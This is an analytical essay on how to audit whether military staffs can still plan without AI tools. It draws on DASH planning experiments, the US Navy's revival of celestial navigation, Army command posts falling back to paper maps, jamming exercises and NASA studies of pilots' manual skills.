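The 48% viable share applies to single options, and a commander usually gets more than one. If each of three options independently has a 48% chance of being viable, the chance that all three fail is 0.52³, or about 14%, so the chance that at least one is viable is about 86%. With five such options it would be about 96%, close to the figure for a single option from the best DASH-3 tool.

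The 86% chance that at least one of the three options is workable only helps if somebody can tell which one it is. A commander who picked blindly would still have a 48% chance of getting a workable plan. Screening and war-gaming bring the odds closer to 86%, so a staff that writes decent options but checks them badly gets little benefit from having three.

It is also doubtful that the three options are independent, because the same people write them all from the same mission analysis. Ground and colleagues list common errors in analyzing courses of action by hand: leaving resources unused, assigning support from units that are out of range, and overcommitting resources. They also found that users who planned drone coverage generally discounted the time drones spend on refueling and maintenance. A staff that makes this mistake in its first estimate will think it can watch a valley all day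 when it can't, and every option that depends on constant surveillance will fail.

Suppose the staff has a 20% chance of making a mistake of this kind, which ruins all three options. Each option's overall chance of being viable stays at 48% if its chance is 60% when the staff avoids the mistake, since 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The chance that at least one option is viable becomes 0.8 × (1 − 0.4³), or about 75%. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

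| Chance of a mistake that ruins all three | Each option's chance otherwise | Average viable share | Chance that at least one is viable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48% | 48% | 86% |
| 20% | 60% | 48% | 75% |
| 40% | 80% | 48% | 60% |
| 52% | 100% | 48% | 48% |

An audit that published only the share of plans that were viable would give all four of these staffs the same score, although the first leaves its commander without a workable plan 14% of the time and the last 52% of the time. Examiners need to record how often every plan in a set fails, which requires giving each staff more than one problem.

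A staff can also do better than 86% if its options fail for different reasons. One plan might work only if the enemy leaves the bridge unguarded, and another only if it leaves the ford unguarded. If the enemy has only enough troops to guard one crossing, one of the two plans will work.

An AI's answers can share a mistake too. In DASH-2, a single change to one vendor's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%, so one flaw accounted for at least two thirds of the bad ones. It isn't clear whether the flaw was spread across all the problems or spoiled every answer to a few of them. In the second case, generating 300 answers to one of those problems would not have produced a valid one.

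### Whether human-only planning is worth the training time

It is hard to see why officers should spend scarce training hours learning to plan in 19 minutes and get it right half the time if a tool can plan in under a minute and 97% of its options work. They could learn to use the tools better, or practice something machines do badly. The DASH prototypes took two weeks to write, so the gap will probably widen. Some writers go further and want to redesign headquarters around AI. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025) argues that Napoleon would recognize the structure of a modern staff, and that headquarters have grown larger with diminishing returns. Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, report that smaller staffs with AI generate better options faster than large traditional ones. Strohmeyer works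 for Scale AI, which sells AI tools to the military, and the Pentagon's AI office supported the study.

AI tools may be unavailable, and then the choice is between trained and untrained people, so the AI's 97% success rate is irrelevant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training raises the chance that each human option is viable from 30% to 48%. If the options are independent, the chance of at least one viable option in three rises from 66% to 86%. If the tools fail in one decision out of ten, this adds about two percentage points to the staff's overall success rate. To match that, the same hours spent learning the tools would have to raise the success rate in the other nine decisions by more than two points, when a tool that is already right 97% of the time leaves only three points to gain.

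The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the tools fail in one decision out of a hundred, the benefit shrinks to 0.2 points, and a second radio link might be a better buy. If the tool manages only 70% because nobody has cleaned its data, practice with the tool would help much more. Caveats about the tool's performance therefore also weaken this case for training people to plan without it. However, an enemy who can jam a link will do so when losing it does the most harm, so the decisions made without AI may matter more than the average decision.

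A stronger reply is that a separate human plan guards against mistakes shared by all the AI's options. Suppose those options all fail together in 10% of cases. If a human team working independently has an 86% chance of producing something viable, both sets would fail in roughly 1.4% of cases (0.10 × 0.14). Another hundred options from the same model might not reduce the 10% at all. The protection disappears if the people build on the AI's answer, as the Army War College team did. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think through a problem before giving it to the AI, and that training show them how the models fail.

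This second reply does not require every officer to plan without AI. A few people could write the independent options while the rest practiced checking the AI's options. Manual planning may not be the best way to teach checking. But noticing the subtle errors in DASH-2 took expertise, and officers may gain much of that expertise by planning without AI, as at Fort Polk.

Richards and Arrington warn that a headquarters that cuts staff because AI is faster may lack the depth to cope with a severed network link or the loss of a section chief during a crisis. They still favor cuts in the sections that produce information, because a smaller headquarters can disperse more easily and gives off fewer signals for an enemy to detect. Jensen and Strohmeyer are keener on small staffs but still expect people to verify the AI's recommendations and take over if networks fail.

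The CADET figures give a rough idea of how long planning by hand takes. If a detailed plan takes 16 person-hours, four planners need about four hours and two need about eight, assuming they can divide the work evenly. Even two excellent planners could miss a six-hour deadline, and more training would help only if it reduced the hours the job takes. A headquarters that has reduced its staff should therefore be audited at its new size, without borrowing planners.

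Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to designate one headquarters as a testbed for AI-enabled staff designs. That headquarters would be a good place to try the scorecard before anyone cuts posts elsewhere, by having staffs of the old and new sizes each plan without AI. If the smaller staff can't produce a usable option before the deadline, the Pentagon would know it has to keep more planners than that.

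## The US Navy's return to celestial navigation

The DASH experiments were too short to show whether a skill fades. The US Navy has a much longer record with a different skill, celestial navigation. Navigators use a sextant, a handheld instrument, to measure the angle of the sun, moon, planets and stars above the horizon, and work out the ship's position from these measurements. The Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation because satellites did the job better, but later decided it still needed the skill.

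### How the Navy dropped the skill and rebuilt it

Trainee officers at the Naval Academy in Annapolis studied celestial navigation for more than a century. A curriculum review that began in 1996 found the required course outdated. In 1998, after consulting ship commanders, the Academy's superintendent cut it and added lessons on computer navigation, according to AP's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*. By then the Global Positioning System (GPS) could locate a ship to within feet. Some celestial lessons continued for a few years. The Navy's officer training program at civilian colleges dropped the subject in 2000 (Arneson, 2015, *Charting a New Course*), and in 2006 the Navy ended celestial training throughout the fleet.

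Rear Adm. Michael White, the head of Navy training, later explained that officers had to learn the Voyage Management System, which combines GPS, radar and electronic charts. "We don't have infinite training time available," he said in Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers*. Army schools that add lessons on AI planning tools will also have to choose what to cut.

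The Navy restored the training in stages. Ships' navigators and their assistants resumed it in 2011. In 2015, on orders from the Chief of Naval Operations, the Naval Academy added three hours of lessons. Accounts differ on when enlisted training resumed. *Written in the Stars*, published by the military's media service, DVIDS, gives 2015, but officials told Ocean Navigator that the curriculum would be ready in 2016. *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (O'Donnell and Chlaupek, 2025) gives 2017 as the year basic lessons returned for junior officers and quartermasters, the enlisted sailors who help to navigate.

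By the time the Navy decided to teach celestial navigation again, many of the people who could have taught it were gone. Terry Carraway, a retired captain, had founded a group in the early 1980s to keep in touch with celestial navigators in case of a national emergency. It had more than 500 navigators at its peak but disbanded in 2002. "The old celestial navigators all passed away," Carraway told the AP. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject, and one of its instructors shared his materials with the Naval Academy. An army whose staffs had forgotten how to plan by hand would have more trouble finding help, since civilian schools have no reason to teach people to write brigade orders.

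### Which failures the Navy was preparing for

Navy officials gave different reasons for the return. A spokeswoman, Lt. Cmdr. Kate Meadows, said fear of cyberattacks had played no part in the Academy's decision, but Lt. Alex Reardon, who taught the class, cited cyberattacks as one reason students needed it (HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*). Arneson, writing for the Academy's public affairs office, discusses cyber threats but considers ordinary faults a more likely cause of failure.

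The cause of a GPS failure determines which other tools the crew still has. If an enemy jams GPS or shoots down its satellites, the ship still has power, so sailors can measure the stars by hand and let a computer do the arithmetic. An electrical breakdown can disable the computer too, in which case the navigator needs printed tables and paper charts. Reardon had served on a ship that lost all power when its generators flooded, and he found it "a little bit scary" not to be comfortable with celestial navigation.

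A cyberattack or a fake satellite signal can be worse than a blank screen, because the display may look normal while showing the wrong position. Some systems can mislead a crew even without an attack. When they lose GPS, they keep moving the ship's symbol at its last known course and speed, according to a 2017 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. A star fix (a position worked out from the stars) accurate to two miles would reveal that the display was ten miles out, but not that it was half a mile out. Similarly, a rough human plan used to check an AI's plan is more likely to expose a gross mistake than a subtle one.

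Even a perfect position fix can't reveal every navigation error. In 2013 the minesweeper USS Guardian ran onto a reef near the Philippines, partly because its digital chart showed the reef in the wrong place. A star fix plotted on the same chart would also have shown the ship in safe water. According to the Navy's report, the crew had relied only on GPS fixes and failed to heed lighthouses, which would have warned them independently of the chart.

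Another of White's reasons for bringing the training back was that officers should understand what their equipment does. He compared those who don't to drivers who blindly follow a car's navigation system to the wrong place. Walter O'Donnell, who supervises the Navy's course for ship's navigators, makes a similar argument in the Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* (2026). He says students who learn the manual methods first can look at an electronic display and notice that something is wrong. This is plausible, but neither man gives measurements to support it.

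### How a sextant gives a position

At any moment, each star is directly above one point on the Earth, which a navigator can find with an almanac and an accurate clock. If the star is straight overhead, the ship is at that point, and each degree lower the star appears means the ship is 60 nautical miles further away. A star 50° above the horizon is 40° from overhead, so the ship is somewhere on a circle around the point with a radius of 2,400 nautical miles.

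A second star gives a second circle. The two circles cross in two places, usually so far apart that the navigator knows which is right, and a third star helps reveal mistakes. Using the sun at noon is simpler. If the sun is directly above the equator that day and is 57° high in the southern sky at noon, the ship is 33° north of the equator, close to the latitude of San Diego.

Misreading the angle by a sixtieth of a degree shifts the result by one nautical mile, and a clock that is four seconds wrong can do the same. The navigator also has to see the stars and the horizon at the same time, which normally limits star sights to twilight, and clouds can prevent them.

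Lt. Cmdr. Ryan Rogers, an Academy instructor, told AP that a skilled navigator using a sextant may get within 1.5 miles of the true position. Reardon said that even a skilled navigator may be off by several miles, while GPS is accurate to within yards. Since 1.5 nautical miles is about 3,000 yards, the sextant is hundreds of times less accurate than GPS.

### Why an error of miles can be good enough

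A ship without GPS or the stars has to use dead reckoning in the open ocean, estimating its position from its last known position, course and speed, and the errors add up. Over 1,800 nautical miles, roughly the distance from Hawaii to California, steering one degree off course would put a ship about 31 miles to one side. An unnoticed half-knot current across its path could add another 60 miles in five days, for a total error of about 90 miles. A star fix taken with a sextant brings the error back down to a mile or two each time.

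How much error a ship can tolerate depends on where it is. O'Donnell said that being five miles off track "is nothing in the middle of the Pacific". In a narrow channel, the same error could put the ship aground. *Celestial Navigation on USS Patriot (MCM 7)* (Fairbanks, 2020) reports that the minehunter used celestial navigation on an 1,100-mile voyage in 2020 but went back to its usual methods near the Japanese port of Sasebo because of traffic and weather. Similarly, a staff that needs ten extra hours to plan without AI may be adequate for an attack next week but too slow for one tonight. An audit should therefore report which missions the staff could still handle without its tools, as well as how much worse it did.

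### What the schools restored

The Academy taught far less in its new lessons than in the course it had cut. The Navy gave much more training to the people who would navigate its ships, including the quartermasters. DVIDS's *Quartermaster A School Prepares Sailors for Navigation* (2020) describes the quartermasters' school.

| Students | Period | Celestial training |
|---|---|---|
| Academy midshipmen | 1990s | A required course, with tests on the sextant |
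| Academy midshipmen | From 2015 | Three hours of theory, with homework and tests |
| Ship's navigators | About 2016 | 26 hours of classes and sextant practice |
| Enlisted quartermasters | 2020 | One of four parts of an eight-week school |

An Academy spokeswoman told Ocean Navigator that midshipmen learned the theory but "do not learn to use the sextant". Peter Hogan, a student in Reardon's class who had first held a sextant that week, guessed that learning to use one in the field could take "a whole year of class". Some midshipmen got more practice outside the classroom. Arneson reports that nearly 600 a year went on summer cruises that included celestial navigation, and the Academy's offshore racing team used it at sea.

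Professional training has continued to grow, with the course for ship's navigators going from five weeks in 2025 to seven, although it also covers electronic systems. The Department of War credits the longer course with a 17% increase in the graduation and pass rates of enlisted students. Those rates measure how students did at school, where the work can be easier than at sea. Lt. Ben Pedersen, the Patriot's navigator, said his school had handed students the sextant measurements to enter into a computer. At sea he had to take the measurements himself, and the solutions were "not always perfect".

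### Whether crews practice at sea

The Navy's written requirements are now strict. The *Navy Enlisted Occupational Standard for Quartermaster (QM)* (2025) makes finding a position from morning or evening stars a core task for fairly junior sailors. They must also detect jamming and false signals, and plot the ship's progress without GPS. The commander of the surface fleet requires ships to practice celestial navigation on every open-ocean crossing. The British government gave mariners similar advice in October 2026, telling them to plan for losing satellite navigation and to practice the alternatives, according to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026).

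Since 2015 the surface fleet's navigation manual has required each ship to complete a day's work in celestial navigation every day. O'Donnell asked more than 1,000 students on his course whether they had ever done one, and fewer than half said yes. Most admitted that it was the first part of the job they dropped when they had administrative work. The poll was informal, and some of the students may not yet have held a job that involved the task, but he asked only whether they had done it even once.

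The Coast Guard had the same problem. Its policy required its largest ships to stay proficient in celestial navigation, but according to the 2017 *Proceedings* article, most sextants received more attention during annual property inventories than from watch officers. The article gives no count of how often crews used them. Practice also varies from ship to ship. DVIDS reports that sailors on the aircraft carrier Eisenhower, where celestial navigation is the backup if other systems fail, practice it every day.

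A rule requiring a brigade to write one order a month by hand could fail in the same way. Headquarters would record that they had complied, busy officers would do the minimum, and nobody would learn much unless an outsider occasionally asked for an order on the spot.

### Two voyages without GPS

In 2020, the Patriot's crew took their own sextant readings but entered them into STELLA, the Navy's program for celestial calculations, and plotted the results on a digital chart. The voyage therefore tested how the crew could navigate without GPS but with power and computers. Sailors in the ship's combat information center followed its position on GPS and could warn the navigators of danger. The captain, Lt. Cmdr. Jonathan Volkle, said that celestial navigation was "rarely practiced at sea".

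In February 2022, the navigator of the amphibious assault ship USS Essex, Caroline Stanton Chlaupek (then Lt. Cmdr. Stanton), took the ship more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to California without GPS, electronic charts or STELLA. O'Donnell came aboard to help, and the two later wrote an account of the voyage. Officers in the combat information center monitored the ship's true position and had orders to step in if it strayed ten nautical miles from its planned track.

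The Essex was five miles off track on the first day, then stayed within two, and was within one as it reached San Diego. It arrived on time, after five days according to O'Donnell and Chlaupek, or six according to the *SNA 2023 Issue* (2023) of Surface Warfare, the Navy's magazine for the surface fleet. The distances off track don't directly measure the accuracy of the star fixes, because steering errors also push a ship off its track, and a ship can be on its track but ten miles behind where its crew thinks it is. The Essex logged its GPS position throughout, so the Navy could compare each fix with the true position, but neither account includes that comparison.

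The navigators had to get used to long waits between fixes, normally 12 hours overnight and twice more than 15 because of clouds. The work was also exhausting. Both experts spent about 18 hours a day on or near the bridge, including three or four hours on calculations. A ship with only one expert might manage this for a few days but not for a month. Similarly, an exercise that ends after a staff's first order could miss a problem that appears by the third.

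The Essex's hidden observers are worth copying in an audit. They knew the right answer, kept quiet and had a limit beyond which they would intervene. The logging rules could have weakened the test, though, because they required the quartermaster of the watch, who also kept one of the two paper plots, to record the ship's GPS coordinates. The sailor was supposed to look only at the coordinates, with the electronic chart shifted out of view, and Surface Warfare reports that nobody shared the position with the navigation team. It would still have been safer to give the log to someone who had no part in plotting.

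The result shows what a well-prepared ship can do. Stanton had trained her sailors since April 2021, and on two earlier ocean crossings they had kept practice plots and checked them against GPS. "That was the only way we could have done it," she told Surface Warfare. A typical ship would not have this preparation or an instructor from the navigation school on board.

Other crews have since made similar voyages. The destroyer USS Porter crossed the Atlantic in 2023 after its navigator and senior quartermaster expressed interest, and O'Donnell says crews now brag about going 3,000 miles without GPS. But crews that volunteer are probably better than average at celestial navigation. The Navy checked junior officers in simulators in 2018, but it doesn't appear to have published an equivalent test of celestial navigation across the fleet.

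### Where planning differs from finding a position

The Essex's observers could compare the navigators' answer with the ship's true position at any time, but there is no true answer to compare with a brigade's plan. Several different plans may be good, and a bad one may succeed because the enemy blunders. Expert judges can grade a plan, but they often disagree, as the CADET study found. Some parts of a plan do have right answers, such as how long a convoy takes to cross a mountain or how much fuel it burns. Examiners can work these out in advance, check the staff's figures against them, and use a panel of judges for everything else.

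Celestial navigation also depends more on one person than staff planning does. The Essex needed helmsmen and people to keep its plots around the clock, but O'Donnell called Stanton "the key to this success". A ship without the skill could recover much of it by bringing in one good navigator who has time to teach. One good planner can't do as much for a brigade, because a workable order depends on what the intelligence, artillery and supply officers each know, and on their agreeing how to use it. A staff could even lose the ability to plan without AI while each member kept their individual skills, if they had never put an order together without it. The Navy's standard for quartermasters lists tasks that individuals must master. A similar list for staff officers would help with training, but even if every officer passed, that wouldn't show that they could plan together.

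Celestial navigation also hardly changes. The sextant dates from the 18th century, and a navigator who began practicing in 1999 was later able to train the Eisenhower's crew. The stars don't react to the navigator. The Army's seven planning steps are fairly stable too, but an enemy adapts, and an officer who last planned by hand before small drones became common would need to learn how to hide a supply column from them. Armies would have to keep updating their manual planning skills for new problems and enemies, even if they never used those skills in war.

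A navigator who loses GPS faces the same ocean that navigators crossed before GPS existed, but a staff that loses its AI doesn't return to the conditions of the 1990s. Sensors may still send it thousands of reports a day, and the enemy may be planning with AI. The staff could be too slow even if it plans by hand as well as its predecessors did.

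## US Army headquarters and the fallback to paper maps

An Army headquarters tracks its units on screens during a battle. If the screens fail, the staff falls back on a paper map, radios and pencils. Soldiers once worked this way every day, and some have worried about losing the skill since the Army first put a whole division on digital systems.

### The first digitized division

That division was the 4th Infantry Division, then at Fort Hood, Texas. The Army made it an experimental force in 1994 and was calling it the "First Digital Division" by 1999. Computers in its vehicles transmitted each vehicle's position, so a commander could watch icons move across a screen instead of radioing each unit for its location.

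*When the Screens Go Dark* (Lindemann, 2015) argues that learning digital systems displaced the skills soldiers need when those systems fail. It cites a 2002 Army Research Institute study of the division, which found that skill at managing digital information fades faster than other skills. Units therefore have to refresh it more often, which takes time from fieldcraft and tactical training. With less practice working without screens, they come to depend on them more. Lindemann writes that by 2015 many command posts had let their paper maps go out of date, and training for a breakdown was too often an afterthought.

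Interviews from the division's early years support part of this argument. For *Making the Transition from Analog to Digital Warfighting*, Dudley, Johnston and colleagues (2001) interviewed leaders and operators in its 1st Brigade, who had more tasks to train and no extra time. Company commanders felt that going digital had doubled their workload. They didn't trust the screens at first, so they also kept a paper map and copied the digital overlays onto it by hand. The 2002 study, as Lindemann quotes it, found that the division was "not manned to conduct operations using both". One brigade commander ended the duplication by banning paper maps from command posts, and later credited the ban with much of his unit's success with the new systems.

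Nobody tested staffs before and after, so none of this shows that they got worse at working on paper. The Army's 2015 handbook describes a loss of detailed planning ability, which fits Lindemann's argument. But brigades spent much of that decade fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan and had little cause to plan large attacks, which could explain the loss just as well.

The digital systems also brought gains. Dudley and colleagues report that staffs routinely analyzed several courses of action, where earlier units had managed one or at most two. The formal planning process was no faster, but orders reached the troops sooner. In their example, a brigade learns at 8 p.m. that it must attack at 6 a.m. If the brigade, battalion and company each use a third of the remaining time before passing the order down, the platoons get it at about 3 a.m., three hours before the attack (10 × ⅔ × ⅔ ×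 ⅔). With the network, the brigade sent out maps and short instructions by 8:30 p.m., and the platoons had them before midnight.

A staff that loses its network could therefore write an order as quickly as before and still leave its platoons with three fewer hours to prepare. Examiners should record when the lowest units receive the order, as well as when the staff finishes it.

The division's big test came in April 2001, when two of its brigades fought a two-week exercise in the California desert. Opposing forces tried and failed to break into the network, according to GCN's *Army's first digitized division touts success at war game*. Col. Jim Barclay, one of the brigade commanders, said he saw the battle more clearly and made quicker and better decisions than before. Because the attack failed, the exercise revealed little about how his staff would have managed without the screens.

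### Running a headquarters on paper

Most of a headquarters' staff works in its main command post, which controls the current fight and plans future ones, according to an Army manual quoted in *Déjà Vu* (Troxell, 2020). Without a network, the center of the post is a large map on a board, covered with clear plastic sheets called overlays, perhaps one for friendly units, one for the enemy and one for supply routes. Planners stack the sheets to see, for instance, whether a supply route runs through an artillery position.

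Subordinate units report by radio at set times and whenever something important happens. A radio operator writes each message and its time in a log, and somebody marks the map. Each staff section keeps its own list of fuel, ammunition or casualties on paper. If the radios fail too, runners carry written messages and copies of the map overlays.

Some units keep a paper map alongside the digital one. A post on the military forum RallyPoint, *green power for the battlefield*, suggests printing the screen every 15 minutes or moving icons on a paper map by hand. Printing is less work and gives the staff a recent picture if the power fails, but nobody gets practice at updating the map by hand. The U.S. Army Reserve described a command post exercise in which two soldiers alternated between a computer and a large paper map, and said that paper was often simpler. A more experienced colleague recalled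 a command post that lost power because the staff had plugged in too much equipment and tripped a breaker.

### One sighting, from radio to map

Suppose a scout sees six armored vehicles at a river crossing at 10:00, driving east at 15 kilometers an hour. The scout works out their map reference, waits for a gap in the radio traffic and reaches the company at 10:03. The company passes the message to its battalion at 10:06. The battalion checks whether another patrol has already reported the same vehicles, then calls the brigade at 10:11. A brigade operator logs the message and hands a slip of paper to an intelligence sergeant, who draws a red symbol on the enemy overlay at 10:16. When the commander looks at the map at 10:20, the vehicles are five kilometers east of the crossing where the symbol marks them.

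Each relay can also introduce an error. The reference 438 712 identifies a square 100 meters across. If a tired operator writes 483 712, the symbol moves 4.5 kilometers. Reading the number back to the sender catches most such slips but takes more radio time. If two patrols on different hills report the same six vehicles, the map shows twelve. An hour-old sighting also looks the same as a new one unless the sergeant writes the time beside the symbol.

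The volume of reports is a bigger problem. The brigade at Fort Polk received about 104 an hour. At 30 seconds each, reading them over a single voice channel would fill 52 minutes of every hour and leave almost no time for orders. A staff working by radio has to make its units report less, so people lower in the chain of command decide what the commander hears about.

Examiners can score this part of the job fairly objectively because they know where the enemy really is. They could plant ten sightings during an exercise and record whether each one reached the map, how long it took and how far off its plotted position was.

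### Two command posts in the field

In November 2019 the 3rd Battalion, 8th Marines, went back to map boards for a two-week exercise at Twentynine Palms, California. Four of its officers describe the result in *A New COC* (Marine Corps Gazette, 2020). They parked three trucks in a U shape and hung the operations, intelligence and artillery maps on the sides. The 19-person command post was working within five minutes. Putting up a camouflage net took another eight minutes, and packing up took ten. A second, identical post ran the battle while the first moved or its staff slept.

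The battalion sent no emails and made no slides, but it kept its radios and used laptops for text chat. Its command posts survived the exercise, while simulated rockets destroyed a neighboring battalion's large tented headquarters within hours. The posts probably survived more because they were small and looked like a few ordinary trucks from the air than because they used map boards. The officers also admit that reports did not always reach the right post after a handover and that everyone was exhausted by the end.

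The officers believe that having fewer computers made the staff talk more and concentrate on what mattered. This is similar to the results of the NASA cockpit experiments with paper checklists, but the officers were judging their own design and give no measure of how good their plans were. The five-minute figure is the time it took to set up a place to work, and the post had just one table for planning future operations.

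An Army cavalry unit had more trouble with planning. In June 2018 the 2nd Squadron, 2nd Cavalry Regiment, drove 181 vehicles from Germany to northern Lithuania for an exercise called Saber Strike. On the road its command posts were spread over more than 146 miles on average. The squadron directed its vehicles with some success using radios and an older messaging system. But Hefti and L'Heureux, its operations officer and commander at the time, write in *Exercise Reveals Capabilities Gaps* that it had "no means to execute collaborative planning while dispersed".

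Ten computers with a shared map and chat, connected by an encrypted cellphone link, helped the squadron change routes and arrange refueling, but they were too few to control the march and plan the next operation as well. To plan together, the forward command post had to join the main one and wait for a satellite link. Hefti and L'Heureux wanted better mobile networks rather than more practice on paper. Their account is evidence that the squadron lacked equipment, not that it had lost planning skill, because even excellent manual planners can't gather around one map when they are 100 miles apart.

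Gathering a staff in one place has also become more dangerous. A 2026 Army doctrine note calls using large, static command posts against a modern enemy "suicidal", according to DefenseScoop's *Hiding in the spectrum*. If staffs are going to stay scattered, they need to practice planning by hand at a distance, because doing well around one table doesn't show that they can do it apart. For example, two sections might read out coordinates until both have drawn the same overlay.

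### Keeping track of a battle and making a new plan

Keeping track of a battle means knowing where units are, what they have done and whether that matches the plan. In planning, a staff decides what units should do next and works out what that will require.

In a hypothetical battle, a drone destroys a bridge at 2 p.m. Within five minutes, the staff has crossed the bridge off its map and located the 60 trucks that were about to use it. The trucks are carrying shells for a 6 p.m. attack. So far, the staff has tracked the battle perfectly.

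The only other route is 45 kilometers long and takes three hours at 15 kilometers an hour. If the convoy turns around by 2:30, the first truck arrives at 5:30. But with a minute between trucks, the last one arrives at about 6:30, half an hour after the attack begins. The staff could put the most urgently needed shells in the first trucks, delay the attack or start it with less artillery. The supply, artillery and operations officers must agree on the choice, and every battalion then needs new instructions. A staff that can only track the convoy could correctly report at 6 p.m. that half the trucks were still on the road, but it could not work out a new plan.

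Large headquarters divide this work between groups called cells. A current operations cell runs today's fight, a future operations cell adjusts the plan for the next few days, and a plans cell looks further ahead. The Army's Mission Command Training Program observes them in Warfighter exercises, ten-day simulated battles for division and corps staffs. At four exercises in fiscal 2024, its observers often praised the current operations cells but saw less cohesion in the future operations and plans cells, according to the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *FY 24 Mission Command Training Program Key Observations* (2025). Those two cells lacked people and had unclear roles. The U.S. Army's *FY 23 Mission Command Training in Large-Scale Combat Operation, Key Observations* (2024) reports that a year earlier, headquarters often fully staffed the current operations cell but left future operations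 without a dedicated planner from each specialty.

These staffs were already better at tracking than planning when they had digital systems. Working on paper would probably widen the gap, because people would be needed to answer the radios, write the log and mark the overlays, and the planners are the obvious people to reassign. The commander would then have a well-kept map but nobody free to plan from it.

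Planning can also fall behind the battle. An article in Small Wars Journal quotes the program's observation that the timing of many planning meetings left their results "dated". If the staff needs six hours to plan by hand and the enemy changes the situation every four, each plan will be out of date by the time it is finished. A staff can save time by planning in less detail, but only if it knows what it can safely leave out.

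An exercise that follows the original order throughout therefore mostly tests tracking. If examiners add a setback, such as losing the bridge, they should score the new plan separately from the map, because a planner with a wrong map may do everything else correctly and still send the trucks toward the enemy.

### Jamming a headquarters on purpose

In May 2026 the 4th Infantry Division again tested a new digital command system, but this time the Army attacked the network in earnest. The exercise, Ivy Mass, involved a dozen high-powered jammers and 11 teams of hackers, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces* (2026). The radios and data links actually stopped working, whereas in many exercises an umpire just tells a unit that the enemy is jamming it. The Army had to simulate the loss of GPS because of domestic restrictions.

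The attackers did best when they jammed the network only partially. Soldiers who mistook the interference for a fault tried to repair their equipment and left their jamming detectors off. Lt. Col. John Brasher, who commanded the opposing force, thought this worked better than a complete shutdown because a brigade that loses everything starts working around the problem.

An audit could likewise make an AI tool slow, or have it fail on every third request, without warning the staff. Examiners could then record how long people keep trying the tool before they switch to planning by hand.

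The Army has published little about how well the division coped. *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026) reports that small devices in the vehicles' cables imitated jamming and forced units onto the backup methods in their PACE plans. Reports of soldiers overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds. Much of the increase may reflect more interference, and the success rate is unknown without the number of failures. The division also had some chance to prepare. *Ivy Mass Pre-Rehearsal for Denied, Degraded, Intermittent, and Low-Bandwidth Exercise* (Cheesman-Miles, 2026) shows its leaders and contractors at a pre-rehearsal.

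A larger experiment followed at Fort Irwin in July. Borgeson (2026) reports in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* that more than 100 assessors collected data there, which analysts used to advise on the technology's readiness. Military leaders judged the command system effective and planned to give it to larger units, according to Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026). They were judging the system, and the published accounts of the two events include no score for a plan that a staff made while its network was down.

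The British-led headquarters of NATO's Allied Rapid Reaction Corps held its own exercise that May, on a disused platform under Charing Cross station in London. Its staff used Asgard, an AI system that could cut 1,000 images of possible targets to the 20 that mattered, according to Soldier's *underground op at charing cross* (2026). In the British Army's *Deep Underground*, the corps commander says he and his staff will rely on AI to combine their data. Neither account mentions a period without AI, though the headquarters may have held one and not publicized it.

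An Air National Guard exercise took away digital systems, and aircrews had to navigate with paper maps and timing. Hutchison, a participant, told Task & Purpose that everybody had learned the method in training but "it's been a long time since they had done that". Hutchison called the experience eye-opening and wanted a paper process that units update routinely.

Some paper-map skills may fade sooner than others. Dudley and colleagues expected soldiers to quickly forget procedures such as restoring a lost connection, but to remember for much longer how to control a unit's movement from a display. If the same applies to paper, officers will forget how to keep an overlay current before they forget how to read one. A short refresher on procedures might then restore much of what a staff seems to have lost, so examiners could test the staff once without warning and again after a day's practice.

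### Losing the network and losing the AI

A staff may still have AI when its communications are jammed. At Ivy Mass, some command vehicles carried their own computers so that applications would keep running when the links failed, according to the U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*. If those applications include a language model, a headquarters that can't reach anyone can still use it to generate three courses of action, based on whatever data it had when the links went down.

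If the AI is removed while the network still works, reports keep arriving faster than people can read them, but planners in different places can still talk, share a map and send out the finished order.

| What fails | What the staff still has | What the exercise mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Network | AI and stored data on local computers | Working from old information and getting orders out |
| AI | Radios, data links and shared maps | Planning by people, and choosing which reports to read |
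| Both | Paper, and whoever is within walking distance | Planning and communication together |

The observers at the 2024 Warfighter exercises warned that cloud tools depend on an internet connection that may not be available in a major war. They also found that units tended to install faster fiber-optic lines instead of practicing with limited bandwidth. The observers recommended long periods of practice on tactical communications alone, and local copies of anything the staff gets from the cloud.

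Local copies are sensible, but they mean jamming will reveal less and less about whether people can plan without AI. Examiners auditing human-only planning have to remove the AI deliberately and, at least the first time, leave the network on. They can then set a second problem of similar difficulty and cut the network as well. If the staff takes 20 hours to produce a usable order in the first test and 30 in the second, the extra ten hours probably come from poor communications, and more practice at writing plans may do little to reduce them.

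## Pilots and doctors tested after automation is removed

Researchers have tested what pilots, doctors and programmers can do after their automation is removed. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the plane's position and guides it along a programmed route.

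### What the pilots kept and what they lost

To test hand-flying, the researchers switched off the autopilot and, in some runs, the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to move the controls. Without either aid, pilots arriving at the airport left their assigned course once in 48 attempts. They strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude five times in 48, compared with once on autopilot. They had more trouble when they abandoned a landing and climbed away, missing 12 of 32 speed targets by more than ten knots in one of the two manual setups. Still, only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practiced with both aids off, so most had kept the skill with little recent practice.

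The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate with radio beacons and charts, a skill none of them still practiced. Nearly all could tune the equipment and fly to a beacon. But four didn't set the final course to the runway, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot made no such errors. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment but failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next. A planning staff with the same weakness might fill in every paragraph of an order without noticing that a change in the second paragraph had made the timings in the fourth impossible.

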